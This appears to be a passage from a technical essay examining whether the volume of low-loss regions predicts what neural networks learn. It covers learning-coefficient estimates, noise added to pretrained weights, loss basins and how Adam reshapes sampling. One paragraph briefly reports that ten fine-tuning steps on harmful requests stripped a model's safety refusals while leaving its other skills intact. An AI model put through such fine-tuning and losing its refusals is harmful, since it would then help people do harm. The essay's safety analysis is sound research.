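The formula for V(ε) also contains the constant c, which the LLC leaves out, so two regions with the same LLC can differ in volume by thousands of orders of magnitude at any tolerance a researcher can use.

### Estimating the coefficient with noise

Researchers usually estimate the LLC by Langevin sampling. Starting at the trained weights *w**, they repeatedly take a small step that lowers the loss, pull the weights slightly back toward *w**, and add random noise. After enough steps, the weights should follow a distribution with density proportional to

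exp(−NβL(*w*) − (γ/2)‖*w* − *w**‖²),

where β controls how strongly the sampler favors low loss and γ controls how strongly it stays near the trained weights. The estimate is

λ̂ = Nβ × (average loss during sampling − loss at *w**).

This works because, in a valley where the loss rises with the square of the distance, the noise raises the average loss by 1/(2Nβ) for each steep direction. Multiplying by Nβ gives 1/2 per direction, which matches the definition.

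*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimates the LLC of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The largest of these appears to be the largest language model with a published LLC estimate. One estimate for it took about three and a half hours on a single high-end graphics processor. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses the same kind of sampling on a nine-billion-parameter reward model, which scores the answers of other models, to calculate a related quantity called susceptibility.

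Urdshals and colleagues compared the LLC with how far they could compress each model. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss rose by 0.5. Models with higher LLC estimates needed more values, and for each model the relationship was close to a straight line over a large range of checkpoints. This is some evidence that the estimates measure something real, but both quantities rose during training, and any two quantities that rise together over time will look related. When fitting the lines, the team also left out some checkpoints that didn't fall on them.

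### Estimates that disagree by a factor of thousands

The absolute values are much less believable. Urdshals and colleagues got LLC estimates in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and they list this among the serious problems with current practice. Under their own theory, each weight needs about (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε) bits. With λ = 300, d = 6.9 billion and ε = 0.5, that is about 0.00000004 bits per weight. The formula is meant for very small ε, but no correction of ordinary size would make that figure plausible.

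The local-volume method gives the opposite extreme. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume around Pythia 31M grew as the tolerance to the power n/2, where n is the number of parameters, which corresponds to an LLC of about 15 million. Urdshals and colleagues' estimate for the same model was tens of thousands of times smaller. Some of the disagreement may arise because Scherlis and Belrose used a tolerance based on behavior, while Urdshals and colleagues used one based on loss. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that KL divergence or the Gaussian prior produced their high exponent.

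The sampling method could also have produced the ε^(n/2) scaling. A random direction nearly always has some component along the steep axes, so the divergence rises with the square of the distance. The distance to the edge is then proportional to √ε, and raising it to the power n to get the volume gives ε^(n/2). This would happen even if half the weights had no effect, so the method can't easily detect the freedom that the LLC is supposed to measure.

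Langevin sampling has a different weakness, which comes from the pull toward the trained weights. For a valley of the usual quadratic shape, Ji and colleagues give the formula

λ̂ = ½ × Σ Nβμᵢ / (Nβμᵢ + γ)

The formula is rearranged here to use the same symbols, and μᵢ is the curvature in direction *i*. A direction contributes its full amount only if its curvature is well above γ/(Nβ). Urdshals and colleagues set γ to 300 and Nβ to 30, so the threshold is 10. Directions with much lower curvature contribute almost nothing, although in theory each should contribute 1/2. That would help explain why billions of parameters yield an estimate in the hundreds.

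Other work confirms that the sampler's settings affect the estimate. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that the estimated LLC of one trained model varied log-linearly with γ when only the sampler's settings changed. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) recommends measuring at several localization radii, because each radius describes the landscape at a different scale. Urdshals and colleagues kept γ and Nβ fixed and mainly compared checkpoints of the same model, which is a sensible precaution but doesn't allow comparisons between models of different sizes.

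The standard sampler may have no good setting for a model with a billion parameters. Ji and colleagues report that, with the usual pull, the sampler moved each weight of Pythia-1B by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. With a pull strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the prior and carried no useful information about the loss. Ji and colleagues avoided both problems by changing one attention head or other component at a time and keeping the changes small enough to preserve the predictions.

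In a study of 154 checkpoints on a bracket-matching task, components whose local curvature changed more also tended to change more in their effect on the answers, with a median correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. The study's method gives a more reliable picture of individual components, but its measurements of them don't add up to the volume around the full model.

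### One region out of many

Even a perfect measurement of local volume would cover only one of the regions that produce a behavior, and there can be a huge number of them. In a layer with 1,000 hidden units, reordering the units alone gives up to 1,000! (about 10^2,567) equivalent settings of the weights. These copies largely cancel when a researcher compares two networks of the same design, but the comparison still doesn't account for the number of different ways to generalize badly.

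In the house-number experiment, the good basins were at least 10^10,000 times larger than the bad ones. But with ten possible digits, there are more than 10^10,000 ways to label 11,000 test images so that 28 percent of the labels are right. Nobody knows how many of these labelings a network could produce while fitting the training images, or how large a typical basin would be for each. If a network could produce enough of them, the bad basins could have more total volume than the good ones even though each was tiny, like the million rare functions in the earlier example.

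Local volume also doesn't measure how likely training is to reach a region. On a toy problem with two classes of points in a spiral, Huang and colleagues stopped ordinary SGD at regular intervals and continued with poisoned training. They easily found a bad solution near every stopping point, yet ordinary SGD passed them all and reached a solution with 98.5 percent test accuracy. They attribute this to the tiny volumes of the bad basins. But the ordinary loss may never have pushed the weights toward those solutions, whatever their size. The measured volumes are compatible with both explanations.

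## What random changes to a pretrained model reveal about fine-tuning

The volume hypothesis concerns networks that start from random weights. Language models start from random weights only in pretraining, when they learn to predict text. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller set of examples or on scores for its answers, starts from weights that already hold a great deal of knowledge. The useful question for fine-tuning is therefore what kinds of models lie near those weights. Researchers have studied this directly by adding random noise to the weights of models with up to 32 billion parameters and testing the results.

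### A prior centered on the pretrained weights

The distribution of random starting weights is a poor prior for fine-tuning, because almost none of the networks it produces can write a sentence. A natural replacement is a Gaussian centered on the pretrained weights θ₀. The posterior over fine-tuned weights is then

p(θ | D) ∝ exp(−‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2σ²) × exp(−L(θ)),

where D is the fine-tuning data, L is the total loss on it, and σ is the typical distance of each weight from its pretrained value. The first factor favors settings close to the checkpoint, and the second favors settings that fit the new data.

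Nothing in pretraining determines σ, so the researcher must choose it. If σ is too small, every draw behaves like the original model, and if it is too large, every draw is broken. The initialization distribution was less arbitrary because training started from it.

Fine-tuning also lacks the variety that random starting weights provide. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, which are both 0 after pretraining, and the fine-tuning data require u + v = 1. The posterior spreads over the line of solutions. Gradient descent on (u + v − 1)² changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays fixed during a run. Runs that start from different random weights therefore end at different points on the line, with exactly the posterior's probabilities. But ordinary fine-tuning starts every run at (0, 0), so they all end at (½, ½), the center of the posterior.

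Fine-tuning runs can differ in the order of the data, but they usually start from the same weights, whereas each run in the experiments of Mingard and colleagues started from fresh random weights. Repeated fine-tuning runs might therefore vary much less than posterior samples do, even if the posterior described fine-tuning correctly on average.

### When the training signal is a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the original model's output probabilities. The distribution with the highest average reward after this penalty is

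π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, and r is the reward. This has the form of a posterior, with the original model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the likelihood. For example, suppose that the original model gives the right answer 1 percent of the time, and that only the right answer earns a reward of 1. With β = 0.2, the right answer's probability rises to 60 percent, and with β = 0.1 to 99.6 percent.

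*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) mentions this interpretation of PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, as one version of the idea that post-training selects among behaviors the model already has. But this posterior is a distribution over answers, not weights, and its formula doesn't include volume. The formula treats two settings of the weights identically when they give the same output probabilities, even if one lies in a far larger region than the other.

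The formula also describes an ideal that training may not reach. Gan and Isola set β to 0.001 in their runs. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, the exponential factor is e¹⁰⁰⁰, and the ideal model would almost never give a wrong answer to a question it had any realistic chance of getting right. But one of their models solved only 35 percent of new arithmetic puzzles after PPO training.

A reward can also define a posterior over weights. The simplest way is to sample weights from the neighborhood prior and keep those that score above a threshold. This is Guess and Check with the samples centered on a pretrained model.

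### Counting better models near a checkpoint

Gan and Isola measured how often such a search succeeds. They define solution density as

δ(m) = P[s(θ₀ + ε) ≥ s(θ₀) + m],

where s is the model's score on a task, m is the required improvement, and ε adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight. For their density measurements the noise had a standard deviation of 0.005.

They tested instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the share of 500 noisy copies that matched or beat the original model rose from 0 percent for the smallest model to 64 percent for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8 to 60 percent. The share also grew with model size when they counted only copies that beat the original by a set margin, such as five points. They call a neighborhood with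 many better models a "thicket", and contrast it with the needle-in-a-haystack search that small or untrained models require.

The copies that did best on one task often did badly on others. Gan and Isola ranked 500 noisy copies on seven tasks, including math, programming, story ordering and chemistry, and calculated one minus the average correlation between the rankings. A value near 0 means the rankings were nearly the same on every task, and a value near 1 means a copy's rank on one task did not help predict its rank on another. The value rose with model size, and they concluded that the copies are specialists.

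To find out what creates a thicket, they trained a small network to continue one-dimensional curves and then drew 1,000 noisy copies. They tested the copies on a straight line:

- Without pretraining, none of the copies continued the line well, even when the noise was large enough to change the network's output.
- After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, the copies continued the line in many different ways, and some of them were close to correct.
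- After pretraining on lines alone, the original network was already almost perfect, so noise could not improve it.

The useful variety near the pretrained model came from varied pretraining. Gan and Isola suspect the same is true of language models but leave the question open.

They also turned the search into a training method called RandOpt. It makes 5,000 noisy copies of a model, scores each on 200 training examples and keeps the best 50, which then vote on the answer to each new question. The table compares the percentage of correct answers from RandOpt, PPO and GRPO. Like PPO, GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method, but it scores each answer against others to the same question. All three methods used the same training computation, and all the models are instruction-tuned.

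| Model and task | Original | PPO | GRPO | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Countdown | 0.1 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 87.1 |
| OLMo-3 7B, MATH-500 (competition math) | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 73.7 |
| OLMo-3 7B, USPTO (classifying chemical reactions) | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 43.0 |

This comparison favors RandOpt, as Gan and Isola acknowledge, because the models trained with PPO and GRPO gave one answer per question while RandOpt took a vote. Voting over 50 answers from those models raised their accuracy on Countdown with OLMo-3 7B from about 69 to about 79 percent, compared with 85 percent for RandOpt. RandOpt did much worse with one copy than with 50.

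Many of the gains also came from correcting the format of answers rather than from better reasoning. On GSM8K with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 19.0 points of RandOpt's accuracy came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions that it had got wrong.

### The same gains without changing the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced RandOpt's gains and then tested how much of the model they had to change to get them. A transformer is a stack of similar blocks, and adding noise to any one block of OLMo-3 7B recovered much of the gain on Countdown. In the first block, adding noise to a single component recovered at least 85 percent of the gain.

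Dufour and colleagues then left the weights unchanged and added random numbers to the model's logits, the raw scores it gives every token in its vocabulary before picking the next one. They drew one number per token and used the same numbers at every step and for every question, so a particular draw might make the model slightly more likely to pick some words and slightly less likely to pick others throughout. They treated each draw as one "copy", kept the 50 that did best on the selection examples, and combined their answers by vote as before.

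The next table gives their results for OLMo-3 7B. They selected from 5,000 copies with weight noise, but only 1,000 with logit noise. In "plain voting", which involves no selection, the unmodified model answers 50 times with ordinary random sampling and the most common answer wins.

| Task | Original | Weight noise | Logit noise | Plain voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
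| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| ROCStories (story ordering) | 65.2 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 |
| USPTO | 28.6 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 |

With 1,000 copies, weight noise reached only 74.7 percent on MATH-500. When Dufour and colleagues compared weight noise with logit noise using 5,000 copies and Gan and Isola's code, they found no statistically significant difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Logit noise was better in three of the remaining six and worse in the other three.

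Plain voting accounts for most of the improvement in this strong model. If the model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, a vote among 50 answers is nearly always right. Selection matters more for weaker models. On Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, plain voting reached 24.9 percent under the original procedure, compared with 33.2 percent for weight noise and 40.4 percent for logit noise.

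A mathematical approximation explains why the two kinds of noise act alike. For small changes,

logits(θ₀ + ε) ≈ logits(θ₀) + J × ε,

where J records how each logit responds to each weight. To a first approximation, then, noise anywhere in the network is noise in the logits, although the pattern depends on the input. At a noise level of 0.001, this formula correctly predicted 89.7 percent of the cases in which noise changed the model's preferred token. It predicted 47 percent at 0.004 and 25 percent at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured density at 0.005, so the approximation says less about that measurement than about RandOpt, which used noise between 0.001 and 0.003.

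RandOpt's success is therefore weak evidence for experts in weight space, because a method that leaves the original weights unchanged does about as well. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure near the checkpoint, and their language experiments only go up to 7 billion parameters. The measured density is also still valid, since it is a count of how many noisy copies score better than the original, but we still need to explain why so many do.

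### What a high density can mean

If noise changes which questions a model gets right but not its average ability, about half of the noisy copies will match or beat the original by luck. A rise in that share from near zero to around 60 percent as models grow therefore shows mainly that the noise badly damages a small model and barely harms a large one. The share of copies that beat the original by a larger margin is better evidence of real improvement, although luck contributes there too when the test is short.

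Robustness could also explain why some copies look like specialists. In a fragile model, a damaging random change lowers scores on all seven tasks, so the copies rank similarly on each task. If the model is robust, more of the remaining differences are due to chance, which is unrelated from one task to another. The rankings would therefore become less correlated as models grew, even if no copy was actually specialized.

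Scores on new questions help show whether a selected copy is better than the original or just lucky. In Dufour and colleagues' Countdown experiment with OLMo-3 7B, the best noisy copy beat the original by 11 points on the selection examples but by only 2.4 points on new ones. Luck alone would produce a lead close to the first figure. Among several thousand equally good copies whose scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would typically score 10 or 11 points above the average. In a comparison on 200 new questions, the original model scored 67.7 percent, randomly chosen copies 69.4 percent and selected copies 69.7 percent.

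This is the closest these experiments come to testing claim (b) near a checkpoint. Choosing the random settings that best fit 200 examples gave almost no further benefit on new questions. But this result comes from only one task and one model, which could already solve two thirds of the problems.

Dufour and colleagues also report that the selected copies do not cluster in any direction, but this is much weaker evidence against useful structure. If one direction in weight space were helpful, the top 1 percent of random draws would lie about 2.7 standard deviations along it. With 7 billion weights, the cosine between two such draws would be only about one in a billion, far too small to notice.

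The scoring can also mislead. On the chemistry task, a program that always names the most common type of reaction is right 31.9 percent of the time. Choosing from 5,000 noisy copies gave exactly that score for every Qwen model and both kinds of noise. The original 3-billion-parameter model scored 7.0 percent, so a copy that always gave that one answer would count as a large improvement under the definition of solution density. On MATH-500, the original OLMo model's accuracy rose from 51.0 to 63.3 percent when Dufour and colleagues let it write up to 2,048 tokens instead of 1,024. Under the tighter limit, any change that shortened its answers could therefore have looked like an improvement in mathematical ability.

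### Wide basins with steep sides

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in random directions and tested general knowledge, math, programming and refusal of harmful requests. Scores hardly changed up to a certain distance and then collapsed. Different random directions gave nearly the same result. By "basin" they mean the region around a model where its benchmark scores stay nearly constant, rather than one defined by low loss.

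The basins became larger and more distinct as models grew. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, performance changed smoothly with distance, so the basin had no clear edge. Pretraining created a broad basin for general language ability, and later training created basins for particular skills, some of which were much narrower. In the Llama and Qwen models, the basin for programming was smaller than the one for safety.

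The sharp edges depend on how one measures performance. Each answer in these benchmarks is either right or wrong, so the weights can change somewhat, making the model less confident, before any answer changes. When Chen and colleagues used benchmarks based on the probability of the text, the landscape was smooth. They argue that right-or-wrong scoring does not fully explain the basins, because inside a basin the model's wording often changed while its final answer stayed correct.

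A short step in the most damaging direction the researchers found destroyed all the abilities they tested. This is compatible with the result for random directions because a random direction in a space of billions of dimensions almost never lines up with a particular harmful one.

Fine-tuning fell between these extremes. The direction from Qwen2.5 7B to its official long-context version behaved much like a random one, while the direction produced by fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, left the basin sooner. Ten training steps on harmful requests removed the model's safeguards but left its other abilities intact. A random change of the same length would probably have preserved both, so even brief fine-tuning can take a model somewhere that random noise around the checkpoint would hardly ever reach.

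This is compatible with posterior sampling, because a posterior depends on the data as well as the prior. Most random settings that comply with those harmful training requests might also have lost their safeguards. Chen and colleagues didn't sample such settings, and finding them by random sampling would be very slow if almost every noisy copy still refuses.

They also prove a bound on how much any fine-tuning can reduce the performance of a model that adds random noise to its weights before answering. If the noisy model has a safety score of 0.9, then after fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance r, its score is at least

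Φ(1.28 − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.28 is the point at which Φ equals 0.9. With σ = 0.003, the guarantee falls to 0.5 once r reaches about 0.004. But noise at that level moves a 7-billion-parameter model by a total distance of about 250, since the typical distance is σ times the square root of the number of weights. The guarantee thus covers a distance about 65,000 times shorter than the noise itself, because it has to hold in the worst direction. The practical claim, that harmless fine-tuning preserves old skills if it stays inside the basin, rests on experiments and is partly conjecture.

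In one of those experiments, Chen and colleagues pretrained a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters while adding noise to its weights, which widened its basin. The model then lost less of its earlier ability when they fine-tuned it with Adam. A wider basin may therefore help a model keep its existing skills during fine-tuning, but the experiment doesn't show that a new solution's volume affects how likely fine-tuning is to reach it.

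### Why small changes can be enough

Researchers knew before these experiments that fine-tuning needs surprisingly little freedom. In 2020, as Gan and Isola recount, Aghajanyan and colleagues found that fine-tuning often succeeds inside a small random subspace of the parameters. In such an experiment, the weights are

θ = θ₀ + P*z*,

where *z* is a short list of trainable numbers and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads them over all the weights. The smallest length of *z* that works well is the task's intrinsic dimension. Gan and Isola also cite a 2026 result in which a model learned to solve math problems through changes to only 13 parameters.

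A low intrinsic dimension helps explain why random search can work in such a large space. Suppose a task depends on k independent directions, and the model improves only if noise pushes it at least one standard deviation the right way along every one. The chance of this is about 16 percent for each direction, so the chance of success is 0.16ᵏ, regardless of how many other weights the model has. That is about 1 in 10,000 for five directions and about 1 in 25 billion for 13. Random search can therefore find simple adjustments easily and still fail at tasks that gradient descent could learn by changing a dozen numbers.

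Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* that most fine-tuning consists of such simple adjustments. They started with LoRA, a popular method that freezes the model and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction's effect normally depends on the input, so they split that effect into its average over all inputs and a remainder that varies. Across 17 knowledge and reasoning tasks and 18 models, keeping only the average preserved 85 percent of LoRA's improvement.

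They then trained only the constant part, as one vector per layer that the model adds to its internal signals for every input. Average accuracy was 74.6 percent, compared with 74.5 percent for LoRA and 62.0 percent for the original models. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, they trained about 40,000 parameters, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA. They conclude that the original model already has the ability and that fine-tuning pushes it into a state where it uses that ability.

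However, with the constant part removed, LoRA still kept 61 percent of its improvement, so either part alone can produce much of it. The constant part alone also preserved less of the improvement when the task was new to the model. It kept 74 percent for an arbitrary letter cipher and a made-up lookup table, compared with 92 percent for simple operations such as copying the input.

These abilities depend on pretraining. After only 9 billion tokens of pretraining, the constant push raised OLMo-2 7B's accuracy on text classification from 57 to 86 percent. On science questions and several other kinds of task, adapted models did no better than always giving the most frequent answer until they had seen more than 105 billion tokens. So fine-tuning an early checkpoint starts from a very different neighborhood than fine-tuning a late one, even if σ is the same.

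Gröger and colleagues explain thickets in the same terms. A noisy copy improves on a task when the noise pushes it into the right state, so improvements should be more common when the region of suitable pushes is wide. To measure that region, they took a trained push, changed its strength and direction, and checked how much of the gain remained. They then randomly searched 300 noisy copies of each model for nine behaviors, such as answering in a given language or format, and tested the 20 best on new inputs.

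In the eight models where the random search found any improvement, wider regions tended to have more successful copies (rank correlation 0.43). The share of cases with at least one success rose from zero for the narrowest quarter of regions to 17 percent for the widest quarter. The relationship is plausible but loose, partly because width was measured in the model's internal signals, while the random search changed its weights. Wider regions also tended to belong to behaviors that the model performed better after training, which may explain some of the correlation.

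The constant push fits well with the logit experiments because a fixed vector added at the last layer changes the logits by nearly the same amounts on every input, much like the random biases that Dufour and colleagues used. Both results suggest that large gains on a benchmark can come from a simple, general change in how a model answers.

### Whether fine-tuning samples by volume

None of these studies counts how often gradient-based fine-tuning reaches each solution, so none of them tests claim (a). Random search finds wide regions more often than narrow ones by construction. The correlation that Gröger and colleagues found applies to random search, and gradient descent may tend toward quite different solutions. Similar scores would not show that the two methods reach the same solutions, because PPO, GRPO and RandOpt could have the same accuracy while getting different questions right.

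Gröger and colleagues provide some evidence about repeated fine-tuning. They trained a constant push for each of the nine behaviors three times, with different random seeds, and tested points on the straight line between two of the results. In the median case, even the worst point kept 99 percent of the gain, so the separate runs had ended in one connected region.

If that holds generally, the basin version of the volume hypothesis explains little about fine-tuning, because it compares the chances of ending in different basins and here there is only one. Any preference between solutions would have to arise inside that basin, where Scherlis and Belrose expect real training to depart from the posterior.

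The agreement between runs may not hold generally. The constant push has very few trainable numbers, so full fine-tuning runs can differ in many more ways. The nine behaviors also had clear targets. Separate runs might agree less if two different rules, such as a shortcut and the intended rule, fitted the fine-tuning examples equally well. Three runs would reveal little about how often fine-tuning learns each rule. If it learned the shortcut 10 percent of the time, there would be a 73 percent chance of not seeing it in three runs, but 100 runs would almost certainly include it.

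Developers can repeat a short fine-tuning run hundreds of times, which is impractical for pretraining. The posterior is also easier to sample near a checkpoint, but only when many noisy copies of it already do well on the task. If the task requires the model to learn something new, almost no noisy copy will fit the data, and random search is as impractical as it is for a network with random weights.

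## How adaptive optimizers change what is sampled

Volume can predict the outcome of training only if the optimizer reaches low-loss regions with probability roughly proportional to their volume. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's step, or with newer methods that transform the gradient of a whole weight matrix at once. Even plain gradient descent does not sample weights in proportion to volume within a single valley.

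### One valley with two curvatures

Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and its loss near the minimum is ½(x² + 100y²). The curvature is 1 along x and 100 along y. With enough data to outweigh the prior, the posterior's variance in each direction is inversely proportional to the curvature, so the variance along x is 100 times the variance along y.

Gradient descent with very small steps shrinks x in proportion to e^(−t) and y in proportion to e^(−100t), where t is the training time. If both starting values come from a bell curve with variance 1, the variances at t = 1 are e^(−2), or about 0.14, and e^(−200), or about 10^(−87), a ratio of about 10^86 to 1. The ratio passes 100 to 1 at about t = 0.02 and keeps growing. Scherlis and Belrose use the general form of this calculation to show that the strong version of the volume hypothesis fails within a valley.

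The failure may matter little on its own, because points near the bottom of the same valley usually compute almost the same function. Along a completely flat direction, gradient descent and the posterior both keep the prior's spread.

Noise can repair the mismatch. In Langevin dynamics the noise is equally strong in all directions, and with tiny steps and the right amount of it, the weights spread out exactly as the posterior does. For SGD's batch noise, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, calculated the spread it produces. For the valley above, the formula in each direction is

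variance = η × c / (2 × B × a),

where η is the learning rate (the step size), B the batch size, a the curvature, and c how much the gradient varies from one training example to another. If c is the same along x and y, the variances stand at 100 to 1, as they should. If c is 100 times as large along y, they are equal, and SGD wanders as far in the steep direction as in the gentle one.

A language model is probably closer to the second case. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) prove in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that the covariance of the gradient noise equals the curvature when a model's predictions match the true probabilities of the text, a condition that real models only approach.

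Mandt and colleagues found that their formula predicted SGD's spread well in a linear regression. The formula assumes a bowl-shaped loss, small steps and bell-shaped noise that stays the same throughout the valley. They add that these assumptions often fail early in training, before SGD has settled into a valley. The formula therefore describes how SGD moves within a valley but doesn't predict which valley it reaches.

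Smith and Le address that choice in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They accept that batch noise is not equal in all directions, but propose that it still drives the weights away from narrow minima and toward broad ones, while the gradient pulls them toward deep minima, and that accuracy depends on the balance. Consistent with this, when they trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images at a constant learning rate, test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, and the best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate. The advantage of small batches shrank considerably when they added a penalty on large weights, so noise is not the only way to get much of this benefit.

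### How Adam rescales the steps

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average *m* of its recent gradients and a running average *v* of their squares. After a correction for the first few steps, the update is

w ← w − η × m / √v,

with a tiny constant added to √v to avoid division by zero. A weight whose gradient is always 0.001 therefore moves about as fast as one whose gradient is always 10. AdamW, the version most language-model developers use, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

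This rescaling changes which solution training reaches. Suppose the loss for two weights, u and v, is (u + 3v − 1)², which is zero whenever u + 3v = 1. The gradient for v is three times the gradient for u, so gradient descent from (0, 0) moves v three times as far and ends at (0.1, 0.3). Adam without running averages moves both weights by the same amount and ends at (0.25, 0.25).

The same contrast holds when the starting weights are random. If u and v are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then after gradient descent u has mean 0.1 and variance 0.9, exactly as in the posterior. After the simplified Adam, u has mean 0.25 and variance 1.125.

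These two distributions overlap heavily, and the KL divergence between them is only about 0.026 nats. But in a network with a million independent pairs of this kind, the divergence would be about 26,000 nats, or 11,000 orders of magnitude. Much of this could cancel, because the density term in Scherlis and Belrose's equation compares solutions that generalize with solutions that don't, and a distortion that affects both groups equally doesn't change the outcome.

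Adam can also bring sampling closer to the posterior. The table applies Mandt and colleagues' analysis to the valley with curvatures 1 and 100, assuming noise variance is proportional to curvature except where noted.

| Method | Variance along x ÷ variance along y |
|---|---|
| Posterior | 100 |
| Gradient descent without noise, at t = 1 | About 10^86 |
| Gradient descent with equal noise in all directions | 100 |
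| SGD | 1 |
| Steps divided by the square root of the noise variance (roughly Adam near a minimum) | 10 |
| Steps divided by the noise variance itself | 100 |

By this measure, Adam is closer to the posterior than SGD is. The calculation ignores momentum, the averaging of past gradients, but Mandt and colleagues show that in SGD momentum changes the size of the spread but not its shape. The calculation also assumes that the steep and gentle directions line up with individual weights, which is a more serious limitation. In a real network these directions usually run across many weights, so Adam cannot rescale them separately.

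### The natural-gradient conjecture

Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive optimizers weaken the effect of volume. Their argument starts from natural gradient descent, which measures a step by how much it changes the network's outputs rather than its weights. Its update is

w ← w − η × F⁻¹ × gradient,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the outputs are to each combination of weights. Scherlis and Belrose argue that an optimizer that moves through the space of functions partly reverses the advantage that the parameter-function map gives to simple ones. If Adam approximates natural gradient descent, it should reduce the loss quickly but generalize worse than SGD. Sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose neighbors also have low loss, should do the opposite.

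They offer this as a possible explanation and did not test it. It depends on several assumptions. One is that Adam is close enough to natural gradient descent, although Adam uses one number per weight instead of the full matrix F and divides by a square root. Another is that reversing the map changes which functions training reaches. Even under exact natural gradient descent, the starting weights come from the prior, so the starting function is still likely to be simple.

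A proof by Mandt and colleagues creates a further difficulty. It shows that SGD samples from the exact posterior within a valley if it multiplies each step by the inverse of the noise covariance and uses the right learning rate. For a language model with correct predictions, that covariance equals F, by Liu and colleagues' identity. Natural gradient descent would then be the optimizer that samples by volume correctly, at least within a valley. If the conjecture is right, the departure from sampling by volume must happen earlier, while the weights are still moving toward a valley.

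The findings the conjecture is meant to explain are also mixed. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares Adam with gradient descent in two-layer ReLU networks that separate clusters of points. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary, while Adam learned a curved one that was closer to the best possible boundary and more accurate on new points. Adam weakened the preference for simple functions, as Scherlis and Belrose would expect, but this improved generalization because the best possible boundary wasn't simple.

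Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, found that the optimizer's effect also depends on the architecture. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet and reused their internal features for other image tasks. SGD's features transferred better than Adam's in a convolutional network but worse in a transformer. They left SGD out of their language experiments because it doesn't train GPT-style models effectively in that setting. SGD, the optimizer studied in most of the theory, is therefore not a practical baseline for these models.

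### Whether the choice between basins survives

Claim (c), that the chance of ending in a basin is proportional to its prior mass, could hold even if Adam badly distorts the distribution inside each basin. Multiplying each weight's gradient by a positive number doesn't move any minimum, because a zero gradient stays zero. It doesn't change the volume of any low-loss region either.

Adam's rescaling of the gradient can, however, change which starting points lead to which minimum, and so can change every basin in Scherlis and Belrose's sense. The relevant comparison is therefore between how often Adam reaches each low-loss area and the volume of that area. Mingard and colleagues found close agreement for Adam in small networks, which suggests that rescaling can leave these frequencies largely unchanged, but nobody has made this comparison for a language model.

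In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that training begins with a short stage in which the weights jump between basins, followed by a much longer stage inside one of them. They expect different optimizers to take different paths through the first stage, which can lead to different minima.

In their small experiments, they trained a network with one hidden layer on three scrambled versions of MNIST in turn, using SGD, AdamW or Shampoo, an optimizer that takes account of how weights affect one another's gradients. Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks, and its network represented the images in fewer dimensions. All three optimizers started from the same weights in each of ten repetitions, so the optimizer or its settings caused the difference. But the experiment measured forgetting across a sequence of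 tasks, and a posterior for a single dataset makes no prediction about that.

Pascanu and colleagues also describe an optimizer that scales each weight's step by a power of the weight's own size. Weights near zero hardly move, so the trained network has many tiny weights that a developer can delete. Ordinary gradient descent behaves in much the same way after a change of coordinates in weight space. Volume also depends on the coordinates, so an optimizer's results may seem unrelated to volume but still follow volume measured under a different prior. This explanation fits Adam less well, because Adam's scaling depends on past gradients and keeps changing during training.

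### Models with the same pretraining loss

Researchers need models with equal loss to separate which solutions an optimizer tends to reach from how fast it reaches them. Liu and colleagues produced such models using artificial text from a random grammar, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They trained transformers with 235 million parameters to fill in missing words and tested whether a simple classifier could predict grammatical categories from the models' internal activations.

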